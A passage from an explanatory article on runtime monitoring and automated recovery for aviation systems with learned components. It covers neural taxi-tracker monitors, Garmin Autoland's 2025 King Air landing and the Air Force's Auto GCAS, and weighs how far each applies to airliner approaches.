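To imitate an unexpected failure, the team used badly trained networks, including one trained only on morning images that had to taxi at four in the afternoon and another trained only on afternoon images that had to taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe, but he doesn't give the number of runs, the distance from the centreline or the number of unnecessary stops. The demonstration shows that the design can work against a defect its builders chose, but not how often it would fail.

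The three monitors have different weaknesses, so they are less likely to fail together. The vision monitor still works if GPS is lost, and GPS still works if the camera lens is dirty. If both fail, the inertial monitor is useful only for a short time, because a constant error b in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½ × b × t² after t seconds. With an error of a thousandth of gravity, the estimate would be off by about 4 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor would therefore be useful for long enough to stop an aircraft, but not to taxi the length of a runway.

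### Switching to another network

A later project, with researchers from NASA and Boeing, tried to keep the aircraft moving when its first network had problems. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes how the project monitored a centreline tracker with R2U2, a tool that checks rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how long or how often something may happen. One rule raises an alarm only if the aircraft's heading stays more than 10 degrees off for ten seconds.

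The researchers first tested the tracker without a monitor, running it in the X-Plane flight simulator from many starting positions. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Results were satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., because the images were darker early in the morning and showed the aircraft's own shadow in the afternoon.

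*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes an extended design with two networks and 28 rules. The table shows how the monitor would respond to four kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | Effect on the tracker | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual light | Success drops in the afternoon, when the aircraft casts a shadow | Permit operation only from 9:00 to 14:30 |
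| Fog | Blurs the image | Forbid operation above a set level of blur |
| Dirt on the lens | Harmless in most places, but risky near the horizon and the front wheel | Switch to the second network, which is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt |
| Aircraft to one side of the centreline | Each network is less accurate on one side | Use the network that is better on that side |

If neither network meets the requirements, the monitor switches to a conventional fallback. He et al. list options ranging from dead reckoning (steering by the last known position, speed and heading) to stopping and calling a remote operator. Another rule limits how often the monitor may switch back and forth.

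The treatment of dirt is the most convincing part. A monitor that shut the tracker down for every speck would cause many false alarms, so the researchers moved a black square around the image to map where it impaired the tracker. In operation, a conventional algorithm locates the dirt and compares its position with this map.

Other rules are weaker. One uses the time of day as a proxy for the angle of the sun, which also depends on the season and the direction of the runway. He and Schumann report that, even in the conditions tested, performance drops after 2 p.m., half an hour before their limit. The heading rule may also respond too late. An aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second with its heading 10 degrees off moves about 28 feet sideways in ten seconds, and braking as before adds 7 feet. If it began 10 feet from the centreline, it would end up 45 feet away, past the 40-foot limit.

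That rule also uses the heading error reported by the network it is supposed to check. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the alarm does not go off. He and Schumann add a navigation source such as GPS, though they treat its measurements as unverified. The second network is also unverified, and the evidence for trusting it comes from simulated tests that showed where it performs well. This is a looser version of the original idea of runtime assurance, in which the recovery function is the part that engineers can verify.

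Neither paper measures how well the switch performs. The success rates are for the tracker alone, so they show why it needs a monitor but not how many failed runs the monitor would prevent.

### When the pilot is the one who fails

In emergency automatic landing, the pilot flies and the automation is the backup, which reverses the usual roles. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in May 2020, is the most widespread example. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 15 aircraft models offer it, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets.

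Anyone on board can start the automated recovery system by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot has not touched anything for some time or the cabin loses pressure. The system chooses an airport and a route based on the weather, the terrain, the remaining fuel and the state of the aircraft. It broadcasts its plan by radio, flies the approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

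A safe recovery here ends in a complete landing, which is much more complicated than stopping on a taxiway. It is still easier than everyday operation, because the system needs only one suitable runway and controllers will clear other traffic, conditions an airline cannot rely on for its scheduled flights.

Approvals have spread quickly in 2026. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) lists four newly certified models, including the HondaJet Elite II and the Pilatus PC-12 PRO. The HondaJet Elite II is the first production very light jet with two turbine engines to offer the function, according to AVweb's *HondaJet Elite II Certified With Emergency Autoland*. AVweb reported in September that both the FAA and EASA had approved the PC-12 PRO's version. Pilatus had been delivering aircraft with the equipment since 2025, but owners could not use it until it received this separate approval.

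### The landing in Colorado

The only recorded emergency use of Garmin's Emergency Autoland so far was on 20 December 2025, and the pilots were conscious throughout. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account. Two pilots were flying an empty King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, out of Aspen. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically.

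Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. On the tower frequency, its synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. On the emergency frequency, another pilot heard one of the crew, apparently speaking through a mask, report the loss of pressure. But the tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio and cleared it to land on any runway. It circled southeast of the airport, landed and stopped. The crew flew it out the next day.

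The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had chosen to leave the system engaged and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud over mountains, in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems. A crew that wanted to change one part of the plan would have had to take back control of the whole flight.

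That seems a sensible choice, and it shows that a takeover can be optional in practice. But the explanation comes from the operator, which had reason to defend its crew. An independent account would help, particularly on what the pilots could see and how easily they could have taken control. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quoted the NTSB as saying it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. No NTSB report seems to have followed.

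Autoland had detected low cabin pressure and reported that the pilot was unconscious, although it had not measured whether the pilot was conscious. The false announcement did no harm here, since a controller would clear the runway for either emergency. It could matter more if a crew needed something specific, such as a different airport.

The event was a real test of the landing function in bad weather, but not of whether the system recognises a pilot who has stopped responding, because cabin pressure triggered Autoland. Autoland is mainly designed for cases more like one in AIN's *NTSB* (2026), in which a passenger had to land a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot's cardiac arrest.

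No Autoland flight has involved a genuinely incapacitated pilot, which is unsurprising. If the fleet has averaged 1,000 aircraft over six years, each flying 200 hours a year, it has flown about 1.2 million hours. At the rate assumed in the 1% rule for pilot health, that would produce about one incapacitation, with a 30% chance of none. The lack of reported false activations is mildly reassuring, although a pilot who cancelled one within seconds might never have reported it. One success in one emergency adds very little to the evidence of reliability from the certification tests.

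### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

The US Air Force has a longer record with automated recovery. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. To avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

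Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at more than 8 g. The jet fell from above three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. Because he was unconscious, a warning would have been useless, as would any assumption about how quickly a pilot reacts.

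The system also helps pilots who are conscious but distracted or disoriented, since they may respond too late. A rough calculation shows how much the human delay costs. For a 5 g pull, of which 1 g offsets the aircraft's weight, the height lost in pulling out of a dive at speed v and angle γ is about

h = v² × (1 − cos γ) / (4 × g).

In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, the aircraft loses 470 metres, or about 1,500 feet, during the pull-out. It descends 580 feet every second before the pull-out begins, so a pilot who took three seconds to react would lose more height than the pull-out itself.

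Because the automation needs no allowance for that delay, it can wait until almost the last moment. Waiting is also its main protection against nuisance activations. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. Shapiro lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting prevention last means accepting that the system will miss some crashes it could have prevented by acting earlier.

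Flight tests ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. This result supports a failure rate below about one in 560 at the 95% confidence level, if the tests resembled real emergencies. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Shapiro's article had forecast that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life.

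This is stronger evidence than anything available for a learned function. The counts come from the system's developers, but when a pilot was unconscious seconds before impact, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The accounts do not give the number of unnecessary pull-ups in service or of crashes that the system failed to prevent. Missing data had also held the programme back earlier. When Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician, reviewed the programme in 2003, he found that an earlier accident study lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate rates from it. Once the hours were added, he concluded that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots responded too slowly or were incapacitated.

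Auto GCAS also has a narrow domain. It depends on GPS and the terrain map, and it does not prevent collisions between aircraft. The laboratory says the Air Force has lost an average of about one F-16 a year to such collisions. A separate system to prevent them still needed a suitable data link.

### How much carries over to an airliner

Each system works partly because of conditions that an airline approach does not offer.

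| System | Safe ending | Best evidence | What is harder on an airline approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace taxi monitors | Stop | Demonstrations with badly trained networks | The aircraft cannot stop in the air |
| R2U2 tracker | Another network, then a conventional fallback | Simulated runs without the switch | Both networks may misread the same glare |
| Garmin Autoland | Land on a cleared runway | Certification tests and one emergency | Flights have to share the airport every day |
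| Auto GCAS | Pull up | 1,670 test pull-ups and at least 12 aircraft saved | Descending towards the ground is normal |

The last difference is probably the most important for the airliner at 300 feet. Auto GCAS can work without identifying the reason for a dive because the danger is easy to measure. The predicted path meets the ground where no aircraft should be. During a landing, the path is supposed to meet the ground, and a sideways error of 20 metres, which is much harder to measure, may be enough to cause an accident.

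The recovery would also have to be gentler. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand only 2.5 g in manoeuvres, and passengers may be standing in the aisle. A pull-up at 2.5 g needs about 2.7 times as much height as one at 5 g from the same dive. The recovery would have to begin earlier, when it is less clear that anything is wrong, so the designer would have to accept more false activations.

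Automated recovery suits some airline emergencies. Fail-operational landing systems already use it, and an automatic go-around would be a good response to a clear camera fault. If a lone pilot collapsed in cruise, an emergency landing system would have time to choose an airport, and if the alarm were false, the pilot would usually have time to cancel it.

However, even a perfect recovery function could make undetected exits more dangerous. In the earlier example, pilots noticed half of the exits that the monitor missed, so perfect recovery after every alarm would still leave about one accident in 2 million flight hours. If pilots then watched less closely because they no longer expected to take over, and noticed only a quarter of the missed exits, the rate would rise to one in 1.3 million. Halving the number of exits that the monitor misses would more than offset this increase.
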